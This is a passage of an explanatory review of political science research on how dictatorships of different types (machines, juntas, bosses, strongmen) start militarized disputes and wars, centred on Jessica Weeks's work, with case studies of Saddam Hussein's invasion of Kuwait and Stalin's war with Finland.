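A long-serving dictator thus cares less about winning than a new one does, and a loss is also less likely to remove her from power. In the model, a leader falls if her overall performance drops below what a rival offers, and a dispute makes very good and very bad results more likely. Suppose a dispute doubles the spread of results but leaves the average unchanged. A moderately secure leader's chance of survival then drops from 84 to 69 percent. A dictator who was almost certain to survive still has a 98 percent chance, so she can start a dispute for purely personal reasons.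 For a leader in serious trouble, a dispute raises the chance of survival from 16 to 31 percent. Political scientists call this last case gambling for resurrection.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested the theory on 178 states between 1840 and 2014. Democratic and non-democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates when they took office. By their estimates, after ten years a non-democratic leader's monthly odds of starting a dispute were about 43 percent higher than at the beginning, while a democratic leader's were about 26 percent lower. The pattern also appeared when they used fixed effects for each country and year.

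These results support the theory but do not prove that tenure causes aggression. Dictators who last ten years differ in other ways from those who fall after one, and country fixed effects do not correct for differences between leaders of the same country. The test also groups all non-democracies together, so it can't show whether party leaders become more aggressive over time or whether only bosses who have purged their rivals do.

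### No wars, but plenty of disputes

In *Dictatorial Peace?* (2002), Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry carried out the first major test by type of dictatorship, examining whether dictatorships of the same type avoid war with each other. They used Geddes's classification to compare pairs of the same type with mixed pairs, and found that no two personalist regimes and no two military regimes had fought a war with each other since 1945. Single-party regimes had fought wars with each other, such as the one between China and Vietnam in 1979.

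The results for militarized disputes were almost the opposite. Pao-Wen Li (2011), in *Reconsideration for the Ideological Cause of Peace among Single Party Regimes*, reproduced the original estimates, which cover 376,728 pair-years between 1945 and 1994. Compared with mixed pairs, the odds of a dispute were 52 percent lower for two single-party regimes and 69 percent lower for two democracies. The odds were 18 percent higher for two personalist regimes and 31 percent lower for two military regimes, but neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate for military pairs is so uncertain that their true odds could be anywhere from a fifth to twice those of mixed pairs.

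War is rare, and most pairs of states never fight one, so whether zero wars is surprising depends on the number of pair-years and the usual rate of war. In Li's copy of the data, 156 of 377,264 pair-years had a war, or about 4.1 in every 10,000. Multiplying this rate by the number of pair-years gives the expected number of wars, *x*, and the chance of seeing none is approximately e^(−*x*), where e is about 2.718.

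The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of regimes. Ten regimes make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The table shows the effect over 50 years. Its last column assumes that these regimes have a quarter of the usual risk of war, for reasons unrelated to their type.

| Regimes of one type at any time | Pair-years | Wars expected | Chance of none | Chance of none at a quarter of the usual risk |
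|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,250 | 0.9 | 39% | 79% |
| 20 | 9,500 | 3.9 | 2% | 37% |
| 30 | 21,750 | 9.0 | 0.01% | 11% |

Zero wars would be unremarkable with ten regimes. With twenty or thirty, it would look like strong evidence of peace only if these pairs were otherwise as likely to fight as any others, and they were not. In the same data, the odds of a dispute were about 19 times higher for neighbours than for distant states, and about ten times higher if a pair included a major power. Geddes classes none of the major powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as personalist or military.

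The calculation also treats every pair-year as a separate event, although a single war can produce many pair-years of fighting. The Korean War produced dozens because it set more than a dozen countries against North Korea and China for several years. This clustering makes a count of zero even less surprising.

The results also depend on how regimes are classified. El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969, when army officers governed both countries. The count of wars between military regimes can be zero only because at least one of the two falls outside the pure military category. When the expected number of wars is one or two, reclassifying a single regime can create or remove an apparent peace between regimes of the same type.

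Older history is also evidence against a lasting peace between personalist rulers. In *The Policy World Meets Academia*, Goemans describes nineteenth-century Central America as a region of personalist dictators where conflict was common. In 1885, for instance, Guatemala's ruler, Justo Rufino Barrios, invaded El Salvador and died in the attempt.

Weak armies may explain why personalist regimes after 1945 had disputes but no wars with each other. A ruler who fears a coup has reason to divide his army, promote loyal officers over able ones and keep the best troops near the palace. Such an army can shell a border post, but it will struggle to sustain an invasion. If so, a personalist regime with a stronger army would not necessarily be as peaceful.

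### Why party regimes had fewer disputes

The finding for single-party regimes is based on many more disputes, so it is more reliable. Peceny and colleagues suggested that a shared ideology, Marxism-Leninism, kept these regimes from having disputes with one another. Li tested this by dividing the 42 single-party regimes into 24 communist ones and 18 others, such as those in Mexico, Malaysia and Taiwan.

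Among pairs of single-party regimes, Li found that those with two communist regimes had the most disputes. They should have had the fewest if ideology were the reason single-party regimes had fewer disputes with each other. Compared with mixed pairs of regime types, the odds of a dispute were 49 percent lower when both single-party regimes were communist, 61 percent lower when only one was, and 73 percent lower when neither was. Every war between single-party regimes in Li's data was between two communist ones.

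Li counts any regime whose ruling party was on the left as communist, so the group includes Tanzania and Zambia as well as the Soviet Union. The figure for pairs with no communist member rests on only five pair-years with a dispute. The results therefore show that party regimes could have few disputes without sharing communism, but not that communism made them more prone to disputes.

Single-party regimes may appear unusually peaceful toward each other only because they are less likely to start disputes with anyone. Suppose each single-party regime starts 1 dispute per 1,000 years against any given state, and every other state starts 2. Since either side can start a dispute, two single-party regimes would have 2 disputes per 1,000 years, a mixed pair 3, and two other states 4.

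Krainin and Ramsay (2018), in *Dyadic Conflict*, suggest why the combination of regimes could matter after all. In their model, two states bargain over something that benefits the whole public and also brings private gains to the elite. The terms each state will accept depend on whether its elite or its citizens decide, so the danger of war depends on both governments. To separate that effect from a general reluctance to start disputes, researchers had to record which state moved first.

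### Who challenges whom

Peceny and colleagues had also found that disputes were especially common between democracies and personalist regimes. They thought democracies were challenging the dictators, perhaps because personalist armies made easy opponents. But their data did not record who had started each dispute.

Reiter and Stam (2003), in *Identifying the Culprit*, repeated the analysis with directed dyads and found that personalist, military and single-party regimes were each more likely to start disputes with democracies than democracies were with them. Democracies do sometimes attack dictators, as the United States did when it invaded Panama in 1989, but such cases do not account for the high number of disputes.

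The Knowt notes give a possible motive. A dictator who expects no punishment at home can threaten a democracy or use limited force, hoping that its government will make concessions because voters dislike long confrontations. This would explain why personalist regimes challenged democracies even though, according to the same notes, they won none of their wars between 1946 and 1992.

In their reply, *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, Peceny and Beer (2003) accepted that directed data were better and used them to study personalist and single-party regimes. Compared with other combinations of regimes, single-party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes with personalist regimes, while personalist regimes were somewhat more likely to start them with single-party regimes.

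In *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, Peceny and Butler (2004) extended the comparison to every combination of Geddes's types, including hybrids. Single-party regimes started fewer disputes with many of the other types and were targets less often. Personalist regimes started more disputes and were targets more often.

Peceny and Butler explained this with selectorate theory. If single-party leaders have larger coalitions, they should avoid risky disputes but fight hard in those they enter, which would deter attackers. Personalist leaders should do the reverse. The theory accounts for both parts of the result. But Peceny and Butler inferred coalition size from regime type, so another difference between party and personalist rule, such as better information or more competent armies, could produce the same pattern.

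### Soldiers or unchecked leaders

Lai and Slater (2006), in *Institutions of the offensive*, argued that this line of research had concentrated on the wrong feature, and that how a regime controls its population matters more than whether one man or a group makes decisions. A ruling party has branches and members throughout the country, through which it can reward supporters, watch opponents and keep ambitious politicians inside the organisation. An army can shoot protesters but has no comparable means of winning their cooperation, so military rulers are more likely to provoke a foreign dispute in the hope of uniting the country behind them.

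Using data from 1950 to 1992, Lai and Slater found that military regimes (juntas and strongmen) started more disputes than single-party regimes (machines and bosses), whether or not one leader dominated. Kim (2016) later found in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* that the difference disappeared after controlling for territorial rivalries.

Part of the conflict with Peceny and Butler comes from differences in how the datasets classify regimes. Geddes's personalist group includes soldiers as well as civilians, so Amin is personalist in her data but military in Lai and Slater's. Suppose strongmen lead three quarters of personalist regimes and bosses lead the rest. The table shows invented numbers of disputes started per 1,000 dyad-years.

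| | If only military rule matters | If only one-man rule matters |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2 | 2 |
| Junta | 4 | 2 |
| Boss | 2 | 4 |
| Strongman | 4 | 4 |
| All personalist regimes | 3.5 | 4 |

In both columns, personalist regimes start about twice as many disputes as machines. Peceny and Butler's contrast between personalist and single-party regimes therefore cannot show whether military rule or unchecked leaders are responsible. Juntas and bosses are the informative cases, because each has only one of these features. Lai and Slater separated the two types and concluded that military rule was responsible. But there were few juntas, and many governed countries with contested borders, a problem that Kim's control addresses.

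The 2002 article also differed from the later ones in measuring whether a pair of states had a dispute, rather than who started it. Its comparison group of mixed pairs averaged many combinations, including democracies facing dictatorships. Two military regimes could therefore have no more disputes than a mixed pair, even if military regimes start more disputes than single-party regimes, the least aggressive type.

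The explanations conflict more than the statistical results do. In selectorate theory, the typical danger is a ruler secure enough to keep power after a failure, whereas Lai and Slater describe one so insecure that he needs a foreign dispute. Both could be true of different rulers, and Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model allows for both. Under either account, a machine should start few disputes, because the party protects its leader from the public but his colleagues can remove him after a failure.

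## Leaders whom insiders can punish, 2008 to 2012

Selectorate theory focuses on how many people's support a leader needs. Jessica Weeks built a theory around whether those people can act together to remove him and, in her later work, what they think of war. In 2008 she studied whose threats other states believe, and in 2012 she tested which dictatorships start conflicts.

### Threats that other states believe

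Most scholars assumed that audience costs, the penalty at home for backing down, made democracies' threats more believable than dictatorships'. Weeks argued that these scholars had underestimated the people around the dictator, such as a politburo or a group of generals, who can also end a leader's career. That danger makes his threats believable only if these insiders can act together, they think less of a leader who threatens and retreats than of one who never made the threat, and foreign governments can see that he is at risk.

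Acting together is hard because each plotter depends on the others. Suppose an official would gain 10 from replacing the leader, lose 100 if the plot failed, and neither gain nor lose by keeping quiet. He should join only if he thinks the plot has more than about a 91 percent chance of success. If failure meant only losing a promotion worth 5, he should join if he thinks the chance is better than one in three. A leader who controls the secret police can keep the penalty for failure high. He can also make officials afraid to tell each other what they think, so that nobody knows how many would join.

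Stalin used the secret police to arrest and kill officials as he saw fit. After his death, the party took the power to try and sentence people away from the police and gave it to civilian bodies. Nikita Khrushchev had less control over the police than Stalin, and he was removed in 1964. The men who removed him acted only after they had secured the cooperation of the KGB, majorities in the party's two leading bodies, and officials from its regional branches. The KGB was independent enough of Khrushchev that he did not learn of the plan in time.

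Officials also need a reason to punish their leader, and they have little if they would lose power with him. Nearly all top Soviet officials kept their posts after Khrushchev's dismissal, because they owed their careers to the party. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, raised many of his most trusted ministers from obscurity, and they stood to lose everything if he lost power.

Weeks saw no reason why party officials or generals would mind a failed bluff less than voters do, since a failed bluff weakens the country's position in later disputes and suggests that the leader is incompetent. Foreigners can often tell whether officials and generals have any power over the leader. Western newspapers reported on Khrushchev's troubles with his colleagues both before and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to news from North Korea, Kim Il Sung had once purged 17 of the 26 members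 of his politburo.

Weeks tested the argument on 1,582 militarized disputes between 1946 and 1999. She recorded whether the target responded with military action, assuming that a state is more likely to resist a threat it does not believe. When she grouped all dictatorships together, democracies met less resistance than dictatorships did. She then separated the dictatorships, mainly by Geddes's types, and controlled for power, borders, alliances and the issue in dispute.

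| State making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

The estimate for military regimes is too uncertain to tell them apart from democracies. The results held when Weeks left out countries with many conflicts, such as the Soviet Union, Iraq and Israel. She also tested selectorate theory's measure of coalition size. States with larger winning coalitions met less resistance, but the effect was no longer significant once she added the regime types.

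Personalist rulers might meet more resistance simply because their fear of coups has left them with weaker armies. Weeks replied that the initiator's share of military power did not predict resistance to the other regimes either. This answers only part of the objection, because the usual measures of military power include population, industry and troop numbers but not officers' competence.

She also uses the outcome measure that Gibler and Miller reject because it can depend on the available records. If the records of personalist regimes are poorer than those of party regimes, some of the difference in the table could come from missing information.

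Evidence from other methods supports parts of the argument. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* does not use resistance as its measure, and its estimates were also higher for dictatorships with a legal way to remove the leader. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) used an experiment with 1,404 Americans to study how people in a threatened country view a foreign leader's threats. The respondents recognised that the leader would face consequences for backing down, and they found dictators' threats as credible as those of democratic leaders. But the respondents were members of the public, whereas a threatened government can also ask its diplomats whether the other leader has rivals or has purged them.

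Ordinary citizens of a dictatorship may also dislike a retreat. In *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes*, Smetana (2025) found this in a survey experiment in Russia, but the effect was significantly stronger among opponents of the Russian leadership than among its supporters. The opponents have little power to punish Vladimir Putin, so their disapproval does little to make his threats credible.

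Higher audience costs can make a leader either less or more likely to start a conflict, so Weeks's account of threats does not establish which regimes start more of them. The answer also depends on what happens to a leader who loses office and on what his colleagues think of war.

### What a leader loses with his office

Alexandre Debs and H. E. Goemans argued in 2010 that leaders care about what happens to them after they leave office as well as about staying in it. Khrushchev drew a pension after his removal, while rebels captured and killed Samuel Doe, the ruler of Liberia, in 1990. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) argues that the way leaders lose office significantly affects what happens to them afterwards. He distinguishes between leaving through ill health, leaving by the regular procedure, and being removed irregularly, for instance in a coup.

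What a leader expects to happen to him after he loses office can decide whether he makes a concession to avoid a war. Suppose conceding would raise his risk of losing office by 20 percentage points, while fighting would raise it by 10 points and do him 6 units of other harm. If he expects a quiet retirement, losing office would do him 10 units of harm. The expected harm is then 2 units from conceding and 7 from fighting, so he concedes. If the same leader in the same dispute expects his successor to kill him, losing office would do him 100 units of harm. The expected harm is then 20 units from conceding and 16 from fighting, so he fights.

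Debs and Goemans built a formal model of this kind of choice. In it, a leader concedes more for peace when the outcome affects his hold on power less and when losing power would hurt him less. They reported that the theory correctly predicted which kinds of nondemocratic regime took part in more wars, but a regime can take part in a war without starting it.

Weeks is concerned with how easily colleagues can dismiss a leader, while Debs and Goemans are concerned with how much he would suffer if they did. This is why punishment seems to make leaders careful in Weeks's account and reckless in the account of Debs and Goemans. The leader of a machine is fairly easy to dismiss, so he has reason to avoid a foolish war. He also usually survives dismissal, so he can accept a poor settlement without much danger to himself. A boss is hard to dismiss, but those who manage it often use violence, so he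 may refuse a settlement that the leader of a machine would accept.

### What insiders think of war

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks turned to the decision to start a conflict. She treats it as a comparison of costs and benefits. A decision-maker considers what victory would bring, what defeat and the fighting would cost, how likely he is to win, and what will happen if he does nothing. If *p* is the chance of victory, *V* its value, *D* the cost of defeat and *C* the cost of fighting, the expected result of using force is:

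*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *C*

A leader should favour force if he expects a better result from it than from peace. The leader of a machine or a junta also has to consider how his colleagues would make the same comparison, because they will judge him by it. The table gives invented values for a dispute over a border province.

| | Party official | Officer | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of victory | 50% | 60% | 60% |
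| Value of victory | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of defeat | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Cost of fighting | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected result of using force | −2 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Expected result of peace | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The party official and the officer would gain and lose the same amounts from the same war. They disagree because the officer is more confident of winning and expects the neighbour to become more dangerous if nobody stops it. The boss does not share this fear, but he values the gains from victory more and expects to suffer less from a defeat.

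#### Party officials

The officials who run a machine made their careers in a civilian organisation, and their profession gives them no particular reason to favour military solutions. They are unlikely to fight at the front, but a war can damage the economy, and a bad defeat can endanger the regime that gives them their positions. They can usually keep those positions under another leader, so they can risk blaming the present one. The leader therefore has to worry about losing a war and also about winning one that his colleagues think was not worth fighting.

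This argument requires party officials to bear some of the burden of a war, whereas Lake's rulers pass that burden on to their subjects. The officials need not be humane or care about the public.

#### Officers

The leader of a junta also answers to colleagues, but those colleagues are military officers. Weeks argues that military training teaches officers to see force as a normal tool of policy, to distrust diplomacy and to worry about what an enemy will do if they wait. They may punish a leader for losing, but they are less likely than party officials to punish him for choosing to fight.

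*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. It was the first statistical test of the view, held by many scholars, that soldiers are more reluctant than civilians to use force because they know what war is like. Sechser suggested that the caution of American officers may come from civilian oversight. An officer who knows that politicians will punish him for a botched operation has reason to advise against it, whereas the members of a junta have no civilians above them.

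Sechser's result fits Weeks's account of officers, but it does not prove that officers' beliefs are the cause. Military rulers may also be harder to restrain, or their countries may have more dangerous neighbours. Later researchers tested the explanation about neighbours.

Evidence about individual leaders helps to separate the effects of military training from those of combat. Horowitz and Stam (2012) collected biographical data on heads of government and found that those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start disputes. Combat may well sober soldiers, as the traditional view holds, while military training without it has the effect Weeks describes. A junta whose members had fought a long war might therefore be more careful than one whose members had never seen combat.

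#### Unchecked leaders

Weeks gives several reasons to expect aggression from bosses and strongmen. Nobody can reliably punish them for a defeat. Their subordinates depend on their favour and have little reason to criticise a bad plan, so these leaders are likely to overestimate their chances of winning. A man who has defeated every rival for personal power is also likely to be very ambitious. He has often used violence successfully on the way up, and may expect it to work against other countries too.

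Horowitz and Stam's results give this some support, because former rebels were the other group of leaders most likely to start disputes. But if violent men both create personalist regimes and start conflicts, part of the link between regime type and conflict comes from the men. A politburo would not change such a ruler's ambitions, though it might stop him from acting on them.

Rulers who inherit power could help separate these explanations. Kim Jong Il in North Korea and Jean-Claude Duvalier in Haiti took over from their fathers and did not have to fight their way to the top as the founders had. If personalist regimes are aggressive because they select violent leaders, heirs should start fewer conflicts than founders, but if the cause is the lack of punishment, they should start just as many. But there have been few such successions since 1945, and each heir also inherited his father's enemies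 and army.

Weeks derived four hypotheses from her argument. Machines should be no more likely than democracies to start conflicts. Juntas, bosses and strongmen should all be more likely to start them than either. The fourth hypothesis compares juntas with the unchecked leaders, bosses and strongmen, but makes no firm prediction. Junta members are professionally inclined towards force, while a boss has nobody to restrain him, and Weeks had no strong reason to think that either factor would matter more.

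### The quarrel with selectorate theory

Weeks's hypotheses conflict with selectorate theory about small winning coalitions. In the earlier example with two leaders, a supporter in the small coalition stayed loyal through a failing war because he had only a 1 percent chance of a place in the challenger's coalition.

Khrushchev's colleagues had much better odds. If nearly every insider keeps his post when the leader falls, a supporter may have a 95 percent chance of a place under the successor. He can then expect $9.5 million from a leader who ends the war, almost twice the $5 million he gets from the present one, so he should desert at once. The coalition still has only 100 members, but the result changes because the party, and not the new leader alone, decides who holds office.

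Supporters' views on war also play little part in selectorate theory. In that theory, juntas have especially small coalitions, and machines also have small ones compared with democracies. Weeks expects juntas and machines to behave differently because soldiers and party officials disagree about when force is sensible. On her account, the pattern Peceny and Butler explained by coalition size would appear even if a politburo and a boss's inner circle had the same number of members.

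In selectorate theory, a leader survives defeat when supporters have nowhere else to go. This describes bosses and strongmen well, but she disputes that it describes every dictatorship with a small ruling group.

### Thirteen questions

To test her hypotheses, Weeks needed separate measures of how much power lay with one person and how much lay with soldiers. Geddes had classified regimes using the answers to many yes-or-no questions about each one. Weeks built her two scores from those answers.

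The personalism index consists of eight questions, including whether access to high office depends on the leader's favour, whether he personally controls the security apparatus, whether the politburo or its equivalent merely approves his decisions, and whether he has disrupted the normal military hierarchy. The measure of military rule uses another five questions, including whether the leader is or was a senior officer and whether officers hold cabinet posts unrelated to defence.

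The personalism score is the share of questions whose answers point towards personal rule, and the military score is the share whose answers point towards military rule. Both run from 0 to 1, and Weeks divided each at 0.5 to get her four types. For instance, a regime with a high personalism score and a low military score is a boss, and one with low scores on both is a machine. Unlike Geddes's personalist group, none of the four types mixes soldiers with civilians.

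The cutoff obscures how much regimes differ. A civilian regime with three personalist answers out of eight scores 0.375 and counts as a machine, while one with five scores 0.625 and counts as a boss. Changing two answers can therefore move a regime from the group expected to be most peaceful to one of those expected to be most aggressive. Regimes that score 0.625 and 1 both count as bosses, although the leader of the second has much more power. The military score has only five questions, so a single answer can move a regime from 0.4 to 0.6.

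Some of the answers also require judgment. An expert who knows that a ruler launched a disastrous war may be more likely to call his politburo a rubber stamp. If that happened often, the index would partly measure the aggression that Weeks wanted to explain. Questions about observable facts, such as whether the leader was a senior officer, leave less room for this error.

### Which regimes started more disputes

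Weeks studied up to 901,540 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 1999. The table gives each type's odds of starting a dispute, relative to democracies. The first column of figures comes from a model with the usual controls, and the second from a model with fixed effects.

| | With controls | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Junta | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| Boss | 1.91 | 1.38 |
| Strongman | 2.30 | 1.33 |

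The first set of results is close to what Weeks predicted. The odds of starting a dispute were about three times as high for a boss as for a machine (1.91 divided by 0.63), and about 3.7 times as high for a strongman as for a machine. Machines look no more aggressive than democracies, which contradicts the idea that only voters can restrain a government.

Suppose a democracy started a dispute with any given state about once in 1,000 years. In a world of 150 states, it would start one about every seven years. By the ratios in the first column, a machine would start one about every eleven years, a junta every four, a boss every three and a half and a strongman every three. These averages assume an invented baseline, and real states direct most of their disputes at a few neighbours and rivals.

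Adding fixed effects narrows the differences. The odds for a boss are now only about 1.6 times those for a machine, and juntas have the highest odds. The result for strongmen is significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent, which means that a difference this large would occur by chance up to one time in ten if strongmen behaved like democracies.

If strongmen and bosses mostly governed countries like the invented Norland, with its bad border, the smaller ratios are closer to the truth. But the estimates in the second column come only from countries that changed regimes, and the years around a coup or a revolution may be unusual in other ways. Mexico had the same ruling party throughout the period, so its long record as a peaceful machine contributes nothing to these estimates.

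The contrast between machines and the other dictatorships appears in both columns, but the ranking of the other three types is not the same in both. The results therefore give stronger support to the claim that civilian officials with power over their leader restrain him than to the claim that one-man rule is the most dangerous form of dictatorship. A later roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, included doubts about the findings on juntas and about how monarchies fit the scheme.

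Weeks also ran models that used the two scores in place of the four types. In one of them, neither the personalism index nor the military index had a statistically significant effect. Her theory may explain why. Personal power should matter a great deal among civilians, because it removes cautious officials, and much less among soldiers, because it removes colleagues inclined to fight. A single estimate for both groups could therefore miss a real effect among civilians. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that each increase in personal power adds the same amount of danger.

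#### Iraq and Kuwait in 1990

In 1990, Iraq and Kuwait were neighbours with a long quarrel over territory and money, and Iraq was far stronger. If a democratic government in Baghdad would have had a 5 percent chance of starting a dispute with Kuwait that year, then by the first column of the table, a machine would have had about a 3 percent chance, a junta 8 percent, a boss 9 percent and a strongman 11 percent.

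A rise from 3 to 9 percent is large for a neighbour planning its defences, though a boss would still have started no dispute with Kuwait in about nine years out of ten. In these estimates, regime type changes the risk of a dispute but is far from predicting a particular invasion.

#### A second look at the data

*Checks and Balances*, a chapter of an online guide to analysing conflict data, combines Weeks's classification with a different list of disputes and a score for each leader's willingness to use force. Without statistical controls, bosses and strongmen started disputes in the largest share of years, democracies in the smallest, and machines and juntas in between.

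Machines appeared more aggressive than democracies in the raw figures, but Weeks found lower odds for them after adding controls. Part of the reason may be that machines included the Soviet Union for most of the period, and a great power with many neighbours has more opportunities for disputes than most democracies do. Weeks reasonably used controls to allow for such differences. The favourable comparison with democracies therefore depends on those controls being right, although the high rank of bosses and strongmen does not.

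The scores for individual leaders fit her theory less well. Strongmen and junta leaders tended to be very willing to use force, as she would expect. Bosses varied widely, and more of them scored at the lower end. This counts against the argument that the struggle for personal power selects violent leaders, because that argument should apply to bosses as well as strongmen.

The chapter then examines whether each type of regime restrained a leader inclined to fight. In machines and under bosses, leaders more willing to use force were significantly more likely to start a dispute. Under the other regimes, a leader's willingness made little or no difference. Weeks would predict the result for bosses but the reverse for machines, where party officials should have held an aggressive leader back.

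This part of the evidence deserves less weight than Weeks's own test. The model uses one observation per country per year and leaves out the country's neighbours, power and possible targets, a limitation that *Checks and Balances* acknowledges. Juntas and strongman regimes may also seem to restrain their leaders only because nearly all of those leaders were willing to use force, which leaves few cautious ones for comparison. Still, Weeks's main results show how often each type of regime started disputes, without showing directly that party officials stopped a leader who wanted one.

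#### Disputes and wars

Weeks's main test covers only militarized disputes, most of which ended without a war. Her odds ratios therefore don't measure how many people died in the conflicts each type of regime started, or how likely each type was to attempt conquest.

The ranking could differ for wars. A party leadership that debates carefully might avoid small provocations and still agree to a large operation that it expects to win. Insiders who punish a failed bluff could also make their leader less willing to back down once a crisis has begun. China, which Weeks generally classes as a machine after 1976, invaded Vietnam in 1979, and tens of thousands of people died within a month.

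## Case studies of six regimes, 2014 to 2016

Weeks turned from disputes to wars in her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She compared how often each kind of regime lost its wars and whether defeated leaders kept their jobs. She then studied two bosses, two juntas and two machines to see who took part in the decisions to go to war and what they expected to happen. In a roundtable by Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), three political scientists criticised the book and Weeks replied.

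### Who lost wars, and who survived defeat

Between 1921 and 2007, strongmen lost 73 percent of their wars and machines lost 25 percent. Michael McKoy quotes the rates for most regime types in a 2015 review of the book, which the Brazilian diplomat Paulo Roberto de Almeida reposted on his blog. McKoy does not give the number of wars, but the percentages imply a minimum. The rate for bosses, for example, is 56 percent, and no fraction with a denominator below nine rounds to that figure, so bosses must have fought at least nine wars. Alex Weisiger, a contributor to the roundtable, gives the exact count for juntas.

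| | Share of wars lost | Number of wars |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 25% | at least 4 |
| Democracy | 28% | at least 18 |
| Junta | 38% | 8 |
| Boss | 56% | at least 9 |
| Strongman | 73% | at least 11 |

With so few wars, a handful of judgments can change the ranking. Japan fought four of the eight junta wars, and Weeks counts the Pacific War as a defeat and the other three as draws. Weisiger points out that Weeks could reasonably have counted Japan's war with China and its 1939 border war with the Soviet Union as defeats too, in which case juntas would have lost five of eight wars. If she had treated all four as a single lost war, as she did for Germany in the same period, juntas would have lost three of five. Either way, their record would look like that of bosses and strongmen.

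The gap between machines and personalist regimes is wider and harder to explain away. Jessica Weeks, interviewed in her university's alumni magazine (*On Wisconsin*, 2018), attributes it to how leaders choose wars, since a leader whose colleagues can oust him after a defeat picks wars he can win. But personalist regimes may also lose because their rulers weaken their armies for fear of coups. A weakened army could lose even a war that a careful government would have chosen to fight.

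In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch reviewed major wars since 1815 and concluded that regime type has little effect on who wins. He thought military strength and the nature of the conflict might explain more. But he compared democracies with authoritarian states in general, so this does not rule out a difference between machines and bosses. Weeks also controlled for military strength.

Weeks found that only 12.5 percent of personalist leaders who lost wars left office within two years. That could be one leader of eight or two of sixteen, and even with sixteen, one more removal would have raised the figure to 19 percent. Later data also show few removals. Foreign Affairs' *Putin's Forever War* (2023) uses data from Weeks and Sarah Croco to show that only 7 percent of personalist leaders since 1945 have lost power during an interstate conflict that began under them. Croco and Weeks argue in *War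 outcomes and leader tenure* (2016) that a leader's fate depends on whether people blame him for entering the war and whether institutions allow them to punish him.

Re: Russia, an analysis website, examined authoritarian leaders since 1900 and found that they were most likely to last another four years after a war with no clear winner, less likely after a victory, and least likely after a defeat. A ruler who can't win therefore has reason to keep fighting until he can present the result as something other than a defeat.

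### Saddam Hussein and Stalin

By 1990, Iraq owed Kuwait billions of dollars for loans that had helped fund its eight-year war with Iran. Saddam wanted Kuwait to cancel the debt. According to the New Yorker review *Everything in Hand*, the emir refused, then increased oil production while prices were falling, which cut Iraq's income further. Saddam planned the invasion with a few relatives and trusted commanders. His army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, learned of it only after it had begun.

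Nobody around Saddam could safely object. His government dismissed his health minister, tortured him and had a firing squad execute him. In a popular version of the story, the minister suggested during the war with Iran that Saddam step down for a while, and Saddam took him into the next room and shot him. *Everything in Hand* calls this version a tall tale. Other ministers could have learned from either version that objecting was dangerous.

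Saddam doubted that the United States would accept heavy casualties in a war. According to the Iraqi transcript, he told the American ambassador a week before he invaded Kuwait that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. His troops reached Kuwait's capital on the first day, 2 August 1990, but an American-led coalition drove them out the following February. He remained in power until an American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003, and the Iraqi government hanged him on 30 December 2006.

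Weeks presents the invasion of Kuwait as a gamble that a leader with more to fear from his colleagues would have avoided. McKoy thinks that Saddam acted more from fear than greed. Kuwait's oil policy threatened the money he needed to pay the groups that kept him in power. The war also kept his increasingly discontented army busy abroad. He may have refused to withdraw because he expected a revolt, and one did follow. McKoy suggests that the Shia and Kurdish uprisings saved him by uniting the army and the Sunni population behind a ruler they might otherwise have overthrown.

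The timing of Saddam's wars supports this view, since a ruler looking only for an easy conquest would probably have chosen different dates. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*, the political scientist Gregory Gause notes that Iraq attacked Iran in September 1980, after Iran's new leaders had encouraged Iraqis to revolt, rather than when the shah's government weakened or immediately after the 1979 revolution. Iraq had also been much stronger than Kuwait for years before invading it, and Saddam might have had a few nuclear weapons if he had waited another year or two.

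The historian Daniel Chardell offers another explanation in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023). As the Soviet Union withdrew from world affairs, Saddam expected about five years of unchecked American power before Japan and Germany restored a balance. He feared that the United States and Israel would use those years to undermine him. By the summer of 1990, he and his inner circle believed that Kuwait's royal family was part of the plot.

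These accounts challenge Weeks on Saddam's motives more than on how he made decisions. A politburo might have believed in the same plot, but its members could at least have asked for evidence. On motives, Weeks expects bosses to be reckless because they are hard to punish, whereas a frightened Saddam better fits Debs and Goemans's theory that a leader fights because losing office could kill him. Both explanations could apply to Saddam, since his colleagues could not dismiss him but a successful coup would probably have killed him.

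Goemans objects that regime type cannot explain the timing of a war. Saddam was just as much a boss in 1989, but he did not invade another country that year. To show that personal rule mattered, Weeks would have to establish what a machine or a junta would have done in Baghdad with the same debts, army and neighbours. The book has no systematic comparison of this kind, and Iraq's own history can't provide one because its regime type did not change during the case study.

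Stalin's invasion of Finland in November 1939 gives some evidence about the advice dictators get. He wanted territory to protect Leningrad, and the Finns refused to give it up. The chief of the general staff, Boris Shaposhnikov, proposed a cautious plan that needed more troops and time. Stalin rejected it for one meant to win within weeks. Few officers were likely to argue, because three of the Red Army's five marshals had died in his purges.

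The war lasted more than three months and killed about 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland then gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, so the war counts as a Soviet victory. Stalin replaced his defence commissar and ruled until his death in 1953. Like the invasion of Kuwait, the campaign began with a bad forecast that subordinates had little power to correct. But the two cases are not fully independent, because Saddam consciously modelled himself on Stalin, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Saddam Hussein* (2007).

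#### Why the two sides did not settle

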